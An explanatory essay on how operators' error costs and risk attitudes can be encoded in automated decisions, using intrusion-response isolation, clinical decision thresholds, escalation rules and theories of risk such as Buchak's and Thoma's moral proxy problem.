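# Encoding an operator's priorities and risk tolerance in automated decisions

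## One event, several right responses

Automated systems now make many decisions that people used to make case by case, such as whether to block a payment, disconnect a computer or install a software update. The right decision depends partly on the facts and partly on what the person or organisation behind the system values and how much risk it accepts. Two organisations can receive the same warning, be equally confident in it, and be right to respond differently. Encoding an operator's priorities and risk tolerance means expressing those preferences in a form the system can act on. The subject draws on decision theory, computer security, risk management and AI alignment, which studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend.

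Suppose an intrusion detector finds the same signs of attack on two machines and puts the probability of a real attack at 70 percent on both. One is a disposable test machine that engineers can wipe and rebuild in an hour. The other is a hospital server that must release each medication order before a nurse can give the drug. The usual first response is to isolate the machine by cutting its network connection, so that the attacker cannot steal data or reach other computers. This is plainly right for the test machine, even if the alert is false, because rebuilding it takes little work. Isolating the hospital server stops the orders, and patients may get their drugs late or not at all. Leaving it connected is also dangerous, because an attacker could alter or lock the records those patients depend on. The hospital may do best to block only part of the traffic, move the wards to paper forms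 before isolating the server, or alert someone on staff.

Real operators make the same distinction. In Marie Curie's *How to manually tag devices*, the British end-of-life charity instructs its staff to label the computers on its network so that an outside security firm, NCC Group, knows which ones it may isolate. All workstations get a label that lets the firm isolate them whenever it sees fit, and all servers get one that obliges the firm to ask first. Another label forbids isolation altogether. (The instruction spells the servers' label in two ways, "ncc_verifyisolation" and "ncc_verifyisolate". A human analyst will understand both; a script that looks for one exact string would miss the other.)

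The charity manages these labels in Defender, a Microsoft security product that has similar distinctions built in. According to Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device*, the decision to isolate a device depends on the severity of the attack and the sensitivity of the device. On critical servers such as domain controllers, which check logins across a whole network, Defender blocks only particular ports and directions of traffic. *Automatic attack disruption* (Sharon, 2025) explains that fully isolating such a machine could disrupt the business. Defender can also isolate a machine without human involvement, but Microsoft limits this to workstations and to verdicts that it keeps at 99 percent precision, so at most one isolation in a hundred hits a healthy machine. Defender releases the machine after a time.

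### Facts, probabilities and preferences

An automated response depends on what happened, how likely each explanation is, and what the operator cares about. In the example, an unfamiliar program started at 3:12 in the morning and contacted an address outside the network, which anyone with the logs can check. The 70 percent is a judgement, but it can be tested over many cases. If the detector gives that figure a thousand times, about seven hundred of the alerts should prove to be real attacks. Whether an hour of late medication is worse than a one-in-ten chance of stolen patient records depends on the operator's priorities, and can't be settled by checking logs or counting cases.

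Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Alignment of AI Systems' Risk Attitudes, and Four Real-Life Examples*, makes the same distinction: people can generally verify the information in an AI system, which may be wrong, but there is no "right" attitude to risk. In one of her cases, a patient's mammogram and needle biopsy had both come back essentially negative, with a little fuzziness in the image. An AI system recommended a further, surgical test. The patient declined, and twenty-five years later she is free of cancer. Paté-Cornell counts the decision as right, although one good outcome is weak evidence for that. The case is more useful for showing how hard it is to separate information from risk attitude in practice. The patient was less averse to risk than the system, but she also knew more about her own health and family history. She could have refused because she judged the probabilities differently,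 because she had different preferences, or both, and a designer who saw only the refusal would not know which to correct.

The consequences of an action, such as how many orders an outage would delay and for how long, are questions of fact, even if the hospital cannot answer them. Often it cannot. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025) points out that an organisation with incomplete records of its technology cannot fully quantify what an attack would do to it. How much the delay matters compared with a breach is a preference. Someone can ask the hospital whether its system reflects that preference, and the law limits which preferences it may act on. Within those limits, though, no standard outside the operator makes one answer correct.

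Giving both machines the same probability is a simplification. Fenigshtein (2025), in *Discover how automatic attack disruption protects critical assets while ensuring business continuity*, argues that an alert on a critical server is stronger evidence of an attack than the same alert elsewhere, because critical servers have less routine activity to set off false alarms and because attackers seek them out. He reports that in 40 percent of the incidents that triggered Defender's protection for critical servers, this kind of information let the product act on weak signals it would previously have missed. So the kind of machine can change the probability as well as the stakes. If a system combines both into a single "criticality" score, nobody can tell which of them produced the response. Fixing the probability at 70 percent means that any difference in the right response must come from the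 stakes.

### The basic terms

The operator is the person or organisation that deploys an automated system and is responsible for what it does. In the example, the operator is the hospital, regardless of who sold it the detector.

An event is what the system detects, described without reference to whom it affects or what is at stake. The unfamiliar program contacting the outside address is the same event whichever machine it runs on. The US standards institute NIST uses the word almost as neutrally in its guidance *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), for any observable occurrence that involves computing assets. The guidance reserves "adverse event" for an event with a negative consequence and "incident" for one that actually or imminently endangers information or breaks a law or policy.

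Context means the facts around an event that change which response is right, such as the machine affected, the time of day and the task under way. Quinn and colleagues use the word more broadly, counting an organisation's culture and willingness to take risks as part of its "internal context". The narrower sense separates facts from preferences.

A policy is the operator's instructions on how the system should respond, whether written as a rule, a goal, a table of costs or ordinary prose. Official guidance does not supply one. Nelson and colleagues list factors that might affect a response, such as how critical the machine is, how far the attack has progressed and how easily the organisation could recover, but they leave each organisation to choose among these factors and weigh them.

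Risk appetite is the amount and type of risk that an organisation is willing to take in pursuit of its aims. Risk tolerance is the limit of acceptable risk for one activity or decision, which managers set in line with the appetite. In a December 2025 report on estimating cybersecurity risk, NIST describes a process in which senior leaders declare an appetite, managers below them turn it into tolerance statements for their own part of the organisation, and the staff who run the systems apply those statements. The tolerances in its invented examples are much more specific than the appetites. A retailer's leaders want minimal disruption to the websites that customers use, and the matching tolerance permits outages of up to 4 hours for no more than 5 percent of customers. A healthcare provider's board has a low appetite for weak login controls, and the tolerance requires a second proof of identity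 for every critical healthcare application. For the medication server, a tolerance might allow no interruption longer than ten minutes during a drug round. If staff cannot bring a risk within the limit, they may go back to their managers to reconsider the limit.

Standards and firms disagree on what "appetite" and "tolerance" mean. The US Office of Management and Budget, whose definition NIST cites, describes tolerance as acceptable variation in performance against an objective. A vocabulary from the international standards body ISO, quoted by the publisher Wolters Kluwer, defines it as readiness to bear the risk that remains after treatment. Elsewhere tolerance means the most an organisation could bear, so a firm willing to borrow $50,000 but able to borrow $100,000 has a tolerance well above its appetite. NIST's glossary entry *Risk Appetite* gives more than one definition of that term,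 and Tophoff complains of "a plethora of meanings" in *A Ball of Confusion*, written for the International Federation of Accountants. Such differences matter in practice because if the hospital gives "ten minutes" as its working limit and a supplier takes that as the point where disaster begins, the supplier may build a system that routinely uses nine.

Escalation means passing a decision to a person instead of acting or declining to act. Marie Curie's label for servers requires it. (Nelson and colleagues use "escalation" for putting more resources or time into a response, and "elevation" for involving higher management.) Escalation takes time, and the attacker carries on in the meantime. Microsoft reports that at QNET, a direct-selling company, Defender isolated a workstation 128 seconds after the first detection. Few hospitals could find the right manager that quickly at three in the morning.

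### Saying what the operator wants

An automated system pursues the goal someone wrote down, which may differ from what that person meant. In AI alignment this is called the value specification problem, and it can occur without malice or malfunction. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) describe the central worry as an AI system that pursues a goal that captures human intentions badly and causes damage as a by-product. Their baseline for measuring the damage is the value people would have enjoyed if no system had been deployed. A responder that halts medication orders over a false alarm falls below that baseline, because the hospital would have done better without it.

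Marklund and colleagues also explain why better knowledge of the world does not remove the problem. They use "empirical uncertainty" for uncertainty about facts, such as whether the attacker is really inside the network. But even a designer who knew every relevant fact would still have to turn that knowledge into a program, and would not know which program was faithful until that work was done. This is specification uncertainty. In their model, all uncertainty about preferences is specification uncertainty, because they assume that people could write out their own preferences given enough time. That assumption is generous for a hospital, where doctors, managers and security staff may disagree, and where perhaps none of them has ever had to weigh delayed medication against stolen records.

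The most familiar failure is an unstated preference. The hospital writes "Isolate any machine under attack as fast as possible" but doesn't add "and keep the medication orders moving", because the orders have always moved. The system then isolates the medication server, as instructed. Exempting that server by name may not be enough, because many servers are virtual machines that share a physical computer with others. With Microsoft's Hyper-V software, isolating that computer cuts off every virtual machine on it, including any that the policy exempts.

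Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, study this kind of omission with a simulated household robot. Its owner, Alice, asks it to go to a purple door but forgets to tell it not to break the vase on the way. A robot that follows only the written goal walks through the vase. Their algorithm uses the fact that people have already arranged the room to suit themselves. It works out how Alice would probably have behaved under many possible sets of preferences, and picks the set that makes the present state of the room most likely. An intact vase in a spot where Alice could easily have knocked it over suggests that she cares about it. The algorithm then adds the inferred preferences to the written goal, and the robot walks round the vase.

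A simpler remedy would penalise the robot for any change it makes. Shah and colleagues tested two such methods, and both saved the vase. But both failed when Alice wanted a fresh battery put in a toy train and her instruction did not mention it. A security system with a strong penalty for change might leave the test machine connected to its attacker, because isolating the machine is also a change. The inference method failed when the vase was moved to a place that Alice would never have crossed. The intact vase was then no evidence of what she wanted, and the robot broke it. Likewise, years of unbroken service from the medication server are evidence of what the hospital wants only if staff had some reason to shut the server down and chose not to. The method also relied on a known model of how the environment works and on features that the researchers picked by hand, and a hospital network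 comes with neither.

Other operators state the preference, but vaguely. Suppose that the hospital's policy reads, "Avoid isolating critical systems unless the threat is serious." The medication server is surely critical, but the policy does not specify whether the label printer beside it is, or whether a 70 percent chance of an attack is serious. Two careful engineers could both follow the policy and build systems that behave in opposite ways. Tolerance statements are meant to close such gaps, but they do not always do so. In another of NIST's invented examples, an internet provider must apply security patches by their deadlines, but must also test them well and keep its service at the agreed level. The statement does not specify what to do when a patch is due and the tests are unfinished.

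A clear, complete and correct preference can also apply to a case its author did not have in mind. "Isolate at once and rebuild later" is a good rule for test machines. But suppose engineers build the new medication server in the test laboratory, label it as a test machine, and move it to the wards without removing the label. The next alert would isolate the server, even in the middle of a drug round.

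Something close to this happened in February 2016 at a hospital the reports don't name. Doctors were threading a catheter into a patient's heart while a program called Merge Hemo displayed the measurements. Techdirt's *Heart Surgery Stalled For Five Minutes Thanks To Errant Anti-Virus Scan* (2016) relates that the antivirus software on the doctors' computer was set to scan every hour, that a scan began mid-procedure and froze access to the data, and that the program crashed. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Antivirus scan disables medical device in middle of heart surgery*, staff had it running again after about five minutes and the patient was not harmed. In the official report, quoted in International Business Times' *Heart surgery patient left at risk after computers crash during operation*, the program's manufacturer blamed the hospital for ignoring instructions to exclude medical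 images and patient data from the scan. The manufacturer had an interest in clearing its product, but nobody seems to dispute the sequence of events. An hourly scan is a sensible precaution on an office computer. The machine in the operating room was, by type, an ordinary doctors' computer, and a policy that divides a network into workstations and servers would probably have put it among the machines to isolate without asking.

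## How error costs and risk attitude decide the action

Labels such as "workstation" and "server" are rough substitutes for the cost of each kind of mistake, which an operator could state directly. A short calculation from those costs gives the probability of attack above which isolating a machine is better than leaving it connected.

### The action threshold

A system that must either isolate a machine or leave it alone can make two errors. It can isolate a healthy machine (a false positive) or leave an attacked one connected (a false negative). Let cFP and cFN be the costs of these errors, and let p be the system's belief that the attack is real. For the moment, correct decisions cost nothing. Isolating is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so on average it costs (1 − p) × cFP. Leaving the machine connected is a mistake with probability p, so on average it costs p × cFN. Isolating is cheaper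 when

(1 − p) × cFP < p × cFN

Adding p × cFP to both sides gives cFP < p × (cFP + cFN). Dividing by the bracket leaves the action threshold, p*:

p > p* = cFP / (cFP + cFN)

A weaker alert than the earlier one might give a belief of 0.3 that each machine is under attack. For the test machine, isolating it needlessly costs 1, in any unit the operator chooses, and missing an attack costs 10. The threshold is therefore 1/11, or about 0.09, so the system isolates the machine. For the hospital's medication server, each error costs 50, which raises the threshold to 0.5, so the system leaves the server connected.

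The test machine goes offline even though the alert is probably false. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, makes the same point about card payments: a bank can be right to refuse a large payment that is most likely legitimate. In his example, the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing an honest customer. If it approves a payment, it earns 2 percent of the amount when the customer is honest and loses the full amount otherwise. On those figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment when the chance of fraud exceeds about 40 percent, and a $1,000 payment when it exceeds about 4 percent.

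The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. The hospital can therefore set the threshold by deciding how many needless isolations it would accept to stop one real attack, without measuring either harm in absolute units. If it would accept nine, the threshold is 0.1.

Treating correct decisions as free requires more care. Elkan criticises a German loan dataset whose cost table charges the bank 1 for refusing a good customer and nothing for refusing a bad one. He argues that the two entries must be equal because the bank's cash flow is the same after any refusal. The same mistake is easy to make with the medication server, because isolating it stops the orders whether or not the attack is real. If the outage costs 50 either way, a missed attack must cost 100 in total, and the 50 in the formula is the difference between those two costs. A hospital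 that entered the full 100 as cFN, and still counted a justified isolation as free, would get a threshold of 0.33 and isolate the server on alerts that do not warrant it.

### When a cost is missing

Suppose the hospital has worked out that a needless isolation costs 50 but has never estimated the cost of a missed attack. If a missed attack costs 5, the threshold for isolating the server is 0.91. If it costs 500, the threshold is 0.09. An alert at 0.3 therefore justifies isolation only if a missed attack costs 500, and improving the detector won't show which cost is correct. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) describe the same problem in medicine in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*. If a model gives a man a 40 percent risk of aggressive prostate cancer and nobody knows whether that is high or low, nobody can use the model to decide on a biopsy.

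Software will act even when no one has specified what its errors cost. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* that classifiers often use a threshold of 0.5 by default. This default treats both errors as equally costly. On the test machine it would be wrong by a factor of ten, and the system would leave the machine connected even when an attacker was likely enough to justify disconnecting it.

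The missing figure need not be exact, though. At a belief of 0.3, isolating the medication server is worthwhile only if a missed attack costs more than 7/3 times as much as a needless isolation, or about 117. Managers who cannot agree on an exact cost for a missed attack may still agree that it is below 117.

The probability also has to be accurate. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing all of a cancer model's predictions by ten. The model still ranks patients as well as before, but a man whose risk is 40 percent is told it is 4 percent and declines the biopsy. A detector with this fault would report a 70 percent chance of attack as 7 percent, which is below the threshold of 0.09, so even the test machine would stay connected.

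### Adding escalation

A third option is escalation, at cost cE. If the person who takes over always decides correctly, escalating beats leaving the machine connected when cE < p × cFN, and it beats isolating when cE < (1 − p) × cFP. Rearranged, the two conditions make escalation the best choice when

cE / cFN < p < 1 − cE / cFP

With cE at 5, the hospital's range runs from 0.1 to 0.9, so the medication server's alert goes to a person at a probability of 0.3 and also at the original example's 0.7. The test machine's alert never goes to a person, because waking an engineer costs more than wiping a healthy test machine. The upper limit for the test machine is 1 − 5/1, or −4, and no probability is that low.

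| At a belief of 0.3 | Test machine | Medication server |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of isolating | 0.7 | 35 |
| Average cost of leaving connected | 3 | 15 |
| Cost of escalating | 5 | 5 |

Escalation can be the best choice only if cE is below cFP × cFN / (cFP + cFN), which is 25 for the medication server and 0.91 for the test machine. When both errors cost the same, this limit is half the cost of an error. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) derives the same result for classifiers that may abstain.

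Machine learning calls this the "reject option", which *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces to papers by Chow and Hellman in 1970. Chow's rule sets the cost of any error at 1 and the cost of rejecting at c, and rejects whenever the probability lies between c and 1 − c. The hospital's case is Chow's rule with c at 0.1. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) concludes that the system only needs to know which of the three ranges the probability falls in, not its exact value. For the medication server, probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 lead to the same action.

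DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, apply the idea to language models that make decisions for people. Under their rule, a model should act alone only when the probability that its answer is right exceeds 1 minus the ratio of escalation cost to error cost. With the hospital's figures, that threshold is again 0.9. They also prove that a constant bias in the model's estimate of this probability raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it more. The model acts alone too often if it is overconfident and escalates to people too often if it is underconfident.

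In their model the person's preference defines the right answer, so escalating always gives the right answer. A manager at three in the morning is less reliable. If the manager gets one decision in ten wrong and each error costs 50, the expected cost of escalating rises to 10, and the range of attack probabilities in which the hospital should escalate shrinks to between 0.2 and 0.8. Delay also makes escalation more costly when the attack is real. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives formulas that allow the cost of rejecting a case to depend on its true class. If escalating costs the hospital 5 when the alert is false and 15 when the attack is real, the range runs from 0.125 to 0.75. Above 0.75, isolating at once is better than waiting for an answer.

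None of these formulas covers an event unlike anything in the detector's training data. Hendrickx and colleagues treat "novelty rejection" as a separate reason to abstain, since a model can be confident and still wrong about such events. An operator who wants novel events sent to a person has to specify that as well as the costs.

### The medical origins of the threshold

Much of this reasoning comes from medicine. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer asked how likely a disease must be before a doctor should treat it without further information. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives their answer, which is to treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. Multiplying top and bottom by H gives H/(H + B), which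 is the action threshold with H as the cost of a false positive and B as the cost of a false negative.

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, added the option of ordering a test. Below a testing threshold the doctor should withhold treatment, above a test-treatment threshold the doctor should treat at once, and in between the doctor should test and act on the result. Like escalation, a test has a downside and is worthwhile only if the result might change the decision. Its result can also be wrong, so both thresholds depend on how reliable and how risky the test is.

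An example from Vickers and colleagues shows how the threshold for treatment depends on facts about the drug. The drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives 1 patient in 100 a serious side effect, such as a stroke. If both harms are equally bad, the drug is worth taking when the risk of a heart attack is above 10 percent. If it cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5 percent. Djulbegovic and colleagues also weight the harm by the patient's own values. By that method, a patient who thinks the side effect is twice as bad as a heart attack should take the weaker drug only when the risk of a heart attack is above 20 percent.

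They also warn against counting a risk twice, which happens when the definition of the disease already includes the outcome that treatment should prevent. Security staff make a similar mistake if they lower their estimate of a breach's cost because breaches are rare, then multiply that estimate by a low probability.

Since patients differ in their thresholds, a diagnostic model may help some and not others. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed decision curve analysis in 2006 to show which. It computes a model's net benefit at each threshold t:

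net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

where n is the number of patients. Vickers and colleagues illustrate it with 10 aggressive cancers per 100 men and a test that finds 4 of them while wrongly flagging 9 of the other 90. At a threshold of 10 percent, nine needless biopsies weigh as much as one cancer found, so the test scores 4 − 9/9, or 3 per 100 men. A biopsy for everyone scores 10 − 90/9, which is zero. For a man who worries more about cancer and sets his threshold at 5 percent, the test scores about 3.5 and a biopsy for everyone about 5.3, so he should skip the test and have the biopsy. An operator choosing between intrusion detectors could draw the same curve. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), a review of 32 performance measures, counts a measure of this kind among the few that are essential to report.

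### Attitude to risk

So far every comparison has used the average cost. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, use two coin tosses to show what an average leaves out. One toss wins 10 or loses 1, and the other wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both are worth 4.5 on average, but almost anyone would treat them differently. A decision-maker's risk attitude is how far they depart from judging options by their average outcome. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, calls the average loss insufficient for a risk-averse decision-maker, who gives more weight to the extremes.

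Suppose an alert comes from the hospital's billing server. An orderly shutdown brings a certain loss of 20. Leaving the server on carries a 0.3 chance of losing 50 and a 0.7 chance of losing nothing, which is an average loss of 15. An operator who wants the lowest average loss therefore leaves the server on.

A risk-averse operator can first convert each loss L into a disutility, a number for how bad the loss is, that grows faster than the loss itself. One common choice is e^(L/25) − 1. The certain loss of 20 then has a disutility of 1.23, while the 0.3 chance of losing 50 has an expected disutility of 0.3 × 6.39 = 1.92. With the same losses and probabilities as before, the certain loss is now the better option, and this operator would accept one of up to about 27 to avoid the gamble. Replacing the 25 with a larger number weakens the aversion. With 100, the certain loss has a disutility of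 0.22 and the gamble 0.19, so the server stays on.

Utility is disutility with its sign reversed. A utility function U gives every outcome x a number so that a system can compare options by their expected value. Paté-Cornell measures risk attitude as −U''(x)/U'(x), where U' is the slope of the function and U'' is the rate at which the slope changes. Dividing by U' makes the result independent of the arbitrary units of utility. If U is a straight line, U'' is zero and the operator is risk-neutral. For the exponential above, the measure is 1/25, or 0.04, at every level of loss. She adds that risk attitude may differ between kinds of outcome, and she handles this by converting everything to one unit, such as dollars. A hospital that is willing to take risks with money but not with delayed medication would lose that distinction in the conversion.

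Risk attitude can reverse the decision about the medication server too. The total loss is 50 for certain if the hospital isolates the server, and 100 with probability p if it leaves the server connected. The exponential curve with a risk tolerance of 25 lowers the threshold for isolating from p = 0.5 to about 0.12. At p = 0.3, a hospital this risk-averse would therefore isolate the server if it couldn't escalate the decision, but would still escalate if it could. The calculation has to use total losses, because applying the curve to the two error costs of 50 would change both equally and leave the threshold at 0.5.

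### Limits and tail averages

Few managers think in terms of exponential functions, and many would rather set a hard limit on the chance of a bad outcome, such as "no more than a 5 percent chance of losing 50 or more". The operator has to specify how large a loss counts as bad and the highest acceptable chance of it. In NIST's example, a retailer's risk tolerance sets a similar limit on the length of outages. For the billing server, the 5 percent limit rules out the gamble, which has a 30 percent chance of such a loss, and leaves the certain loss of 20.

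A limit is easy to state and check, but it doesn't account for how far a loss exceeds the threshold. A 4 percent chance of losing 5,000 passes just as a 4 percent chance of losing 50 does. Sometimes no option passes. For example, isolating the medication server loses 50 for certain, and leaving it connected gives a 30 percent chance of losing 100. The operator must therefore also state what the system should do when every option breaks the limit.

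Conditional value at risk, also called expected shortfall in finance, is the average loss over the worst cases, for instance the worst 5 percent, so it reflects the size of extreme losses. At that share, a 4 percent chance of losing 50 scores 40, because four-fifths of the worst cases lose 50 and the rest lose nothing. A 4 percent chance of losing 5,000 scores 4,000. The operator supplies a numerical loss for every outcome and expresses risk attitude through the share of cases to average over. In the billing server example, an operator who averages over the worst half of cases gets 30 for the gamble and takes the certain loss of 20, while one who averages over all cases gets 15 and gambles. The two options tie when the share is three-quarters.

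### The Allais choices

Some theorists think that no utility function, however curved, can represent certain reasonable attitudes to risk. Their best-known evidence comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, who in 1953 published a pair of choices that Clatterbuck and colleagues retell:

| Choice | Option | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | $1 million for certain |
| 1 | B | 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million, 1% chance of nothing |
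| 2 | C | 11% chance of $1 million, 89% chance of nothing |
| 2 | D | 10% chance of $5 million, 90% chance of nothing |

Most people prefer A to B and D to C. Let u(1) and u(5) be the utilities of $1 million and $5 million, and let the utility of winning nothing be zero. Preferring A to B means that u(1) is greater than 0.89 × u(1) + 0.10 × u(5), so 0.11 × u(1) is greater than 0.10 × u(5). Preferring D to C means that 0.10 × u(5) is greater than 0.11 × u(1). These two inequalities contradict each other, whatever the shape of the utility curve. People seem to value the certainty of A for its own sake, which a utility function leaves out because it scores each outcome without regard to what else might have happened.

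The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility allows both choices. It starts from the utility of an option's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. For a risk-neutral operator, r(p) is p. A cautious one might use p², which makes a 70 percent chance of improvement count as 49 percent. With p², if u(1) is 1 and u(5) is 2, option A scores 1 and B scores 0.99² + 0.10², or 0.9901, while C scores 0.0121 and D scores 0.02. On the billing server, with utility as a straight line, the gamble scores −50 + 0.49 × 50, or −25.5, which is worse than a certain −20. To use this method, the hospital would have to state how much each chance of doing better counts, as well as a utility for every outcome.

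Defenders of expected utility can answer that the Allais choices are a mistake. Each option can be described as a draw from 100 numbered lottery tickets. Tickets 12 to 100 pay $1 million under both A and B, and nothing under both C and D, so they cannot affect either comparison. On the remaining eleven tickets, both choices offer the same two options, which are $1 million on every ticket, or $5 million on ten and nothing on the other. They argue that someone who sees this should choose the same way both times. On that view, a system that copied people's usual answers would be copying an error.

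Another reply is to keep the common choices but describe the outcomes differently. Getting nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than getting nothing in a long shot, because it brings regret. If u(1) is 1 and u(5) is 1.2, both common choices are consistent as long as getting nothing with regret has a utility below −1. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss building the risk attitude into the utilities in this way, but do not favour it. One drawback for an automated system is that an outcome's utility depends on which other options were available, so the hospital could not reuse one number for "server lost". An organisation may not feel regret, but its managers may well have to explain why they turned down the safe option.

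Expected utility can also be defended by its long-run results. If the hospital faced a thousand independent gambles like the one on the billing server, it would lose 20,000 by always taking the certain loss and about 15,000 by always gambling. In 95 of 100 such runs, the total loss from gambling would fall between roughly 13,600 and 16,400. Strong caution on every small alert therefore increases total losses. If the system applies the exponential curve or Buchak's weighting one alert at a time, this objection counts equally against both. But the saving from gambling depends on the alerts being independent. If all thousand servers ran the same flawed program and one attacker could exploit it everywhere, the hospital would face a 0.3 chance of losing 50,000 at once.

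## Whose attitude to risk the system should carry

If one hospital runs all thousand servers, it ends up about 5,000 better off by taking all thousand independent gambles. If a thousand hospitals run one server each and all buy the same automated responder, each hospital faces only a single choice between losing 20 for certain and a 30 percent chance of losing 50. The supplier sees the total across all the hospitals, because one setting in its product decides every case. So a supplier and a cautious hospital can agree on all the figures and still want different settings.

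### The moral proxy problem

A system that cannot bear moral responsibility makes decisions on someone's behalf, and it is often unclear whose. The philosopher Johanna Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*. The system may stand in for what she calls a low-level agent, the person who would otherwise have made the decision, such as a driver. Or it may stand in for a high-level agent, someone who can set the behaviour of many systems at once, such as a designer or a regulator. A regulator is choosing a policy for all the dangerous moments such systems will face, whereas a driver has to deal with only one.

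In one of Thoma's examples, a rescue centre has a single team and two accidents. The team would certainly save one person at the first accident, and would have an even chance of saving three people or nobody at the second. A risk-neutral system always picks the second, because it would save 1.5 lives on average rather than 1. Thoma thinks that many people would pick the first, even with time to reflect, and that they would be neither irrational nor immoral. For readers who disagree, she lowers the chance of saving three to 34 percent. Risk neutrality still favours the second accident, but by only 0.02 lives on average, and it is hard to see what would be wrong with saving the one person for sure.

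Thoma uses lives rather than money in her example because someone who prefers a certain £100 to an even chance of £300 may simply have less use for the extra money. The third life saved is worth as much as the first, so caution here must be an attitude to risk itself, of the kind that Buchak's theory allows. The usual way of building AI systems excludes such an attitude, because designers write an objective that scores how well the system does, then program or train the system to maximise the average score. Thoma points out that this commits them to risk neutrality, and that few of them acknowledge it.

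She argues that a system standing in for an individual should be able to be cautious where that individual would be. It seems unfair to hold users responsible for a choice that they did not control and that makes sense only across thousands of cases. Where reasonable people disagree about risk, a company or government can stay neutral by letting each person decide, for instance with an adjustable setting.

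The case for avoiding risk is weaker for someone who must decide a hundred independent rescues at once. Always choosing the first accident saves 100 people. Always choosing the second saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5 percent chance of saving fewer than 100. Thoma gives a similar case for self-driving cars. Staying in lane carries a 0.3 percent chance of killing a person who is stumbling by the roadside, and changing lanes carries a 0.1 percent chance of killing two people in another car. A driver might stay in lane to rule out two deaths. Over 100,000 such situations, however, staying in lane kills about 300 people, while changing lanes kills about 200, with only a 0.7 percent chance of killing more than 250. Thoma concludes that risk neutrality is the only reasonable setting for someone deciding all these cases together.

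The billing server follows the same pattern. Over n independent cases, shutting down every time costs 20n. Leaving the server on every time costs 15n on average, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from that average) of

50 × √(n × 0.3 × 0.7)

For 1,000 servers, the standard deviation of the total cost of gambling is about 725, so the 20,000 cost of caution is almost seven standard deviations above the average cost of gambling. Gambling costs more than caution only if more than 400 of the servers suffer the loss, and on average 300 do.

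| Independent cases | Cost of always shutting down | Average cost of always gambling | Chance that gambling costs more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 15 | 30% |
| 10 | 200 | 150 | 15% |
| 100 | 2,000 | 1,500 | about 1% |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 15,000 | less than one in a billion |

The smaller a gamble's average advantage, the more cases it takes for the gamble to come out ahead reliably. In the rescue example with 34 percent odds, a hundred risky choices save 102 people on average, but there is still a 46 percent chance that they save fewer than 100. It would take about 27,000 rescues to bring that chance down to 1 percent. A regional rescue service will never control that many decisions of one kind, though a maker of self-driving cars may.

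Even when the total is clear, a cautious hospital has no reason of its own to accept the supplier's setting. Thoma contrasts these cases with traffic, where every driver can gain if all cars follow a common driving style. A hospital's odds do not improve when other hospitals gamble. Insurance could change that. If each of the thousand hospitals paid 17 into a common fund, the fund would almost certainly cover all the losses, and each hospital would be better off than if it lost 20. This works for money but not for patients, because no fund can spread one patient's death across a thousand hospitals.

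### When the losses come together

Thoma assumes that the repeated cases are independent, but servers often are not. Suppose the thousand servers fall into ten groups of a hundred, and each group shares one flawed program. The supplier then has ten gambles of 5,000 each instead of a thousand gambles of 50. The average loss is still 15,000, but the standard deviation is ten times as large, at about 7,250. The chance that gambling loses more than caution does is 15 percent, the same as for ten single servers. If all thousand share one program, that chance is 30 percent, the same as for one server, and the bad outcome is a loss of 50,000.

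The reliability of the average therefore depends on the number of separate causes, however many servers there are. A hospital group that could not survive a loss of 50,000 has good reason to pay the certain 20,000. Its caution is still reasonable when it considers the total, because the total is itself one large gamble.

Automation also introduces a shared source of error. Security staff at a thousand hospitals would misjudge alerts in different directions, at least to some extent, but a thousand copies of one detector are wrong in the same direction. Gambling on the billing server has the lower average cost only while the true chance of the loss is below 0.4. If the detector reports 0.3 everywhere and the true figure is 0.5, gambling costs about 25,000 over a thousand cases. Repeating the gamble that many times makes a bad overall result almost certain, just as it would make a good one almost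 certain if the estimate were correct.

The supplier can learn from the results, which gives it an advantage over any single hospital. If the detector predicted thirty losses in the first hundred cases and the supplier sees fifty, it can correct the probability before the other nine hundred. This requires the cases to arrive one after another, so the supplier would have no time to make the correction if an attacker struck all thousand servers on the same night.

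### Proxy agents and off-the-shelf tools

Clatterbuck and colleagues offer two models of the relationship between an AI system and its user. A proxy agent represents its user and should copy the user's attitude to risk. One example is an assistant that sends emails and arranges meetings in someone's name, since other people will assume its choices are that person's own. An off-the-shelf tool exists to produce a good result. Its developer sets or tightly limits its attitude to risk, and users choose among tools by their track records.

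They base the second model on the retirement fund. They reproduce a comparison by the broker Charles Schwab of how $10,000 would have grown between 1970 and 2014. A conservative portfolio would have reached $389,519, with a maximum loss of 14 percent, while an aggressive one would have reached $892,028, with a maximum loss of 44.4 percent. An ordinary saver can understand that choice without decision theory. The experts also limit the choice by offering no portfolio that holds only stocks or only bonds.

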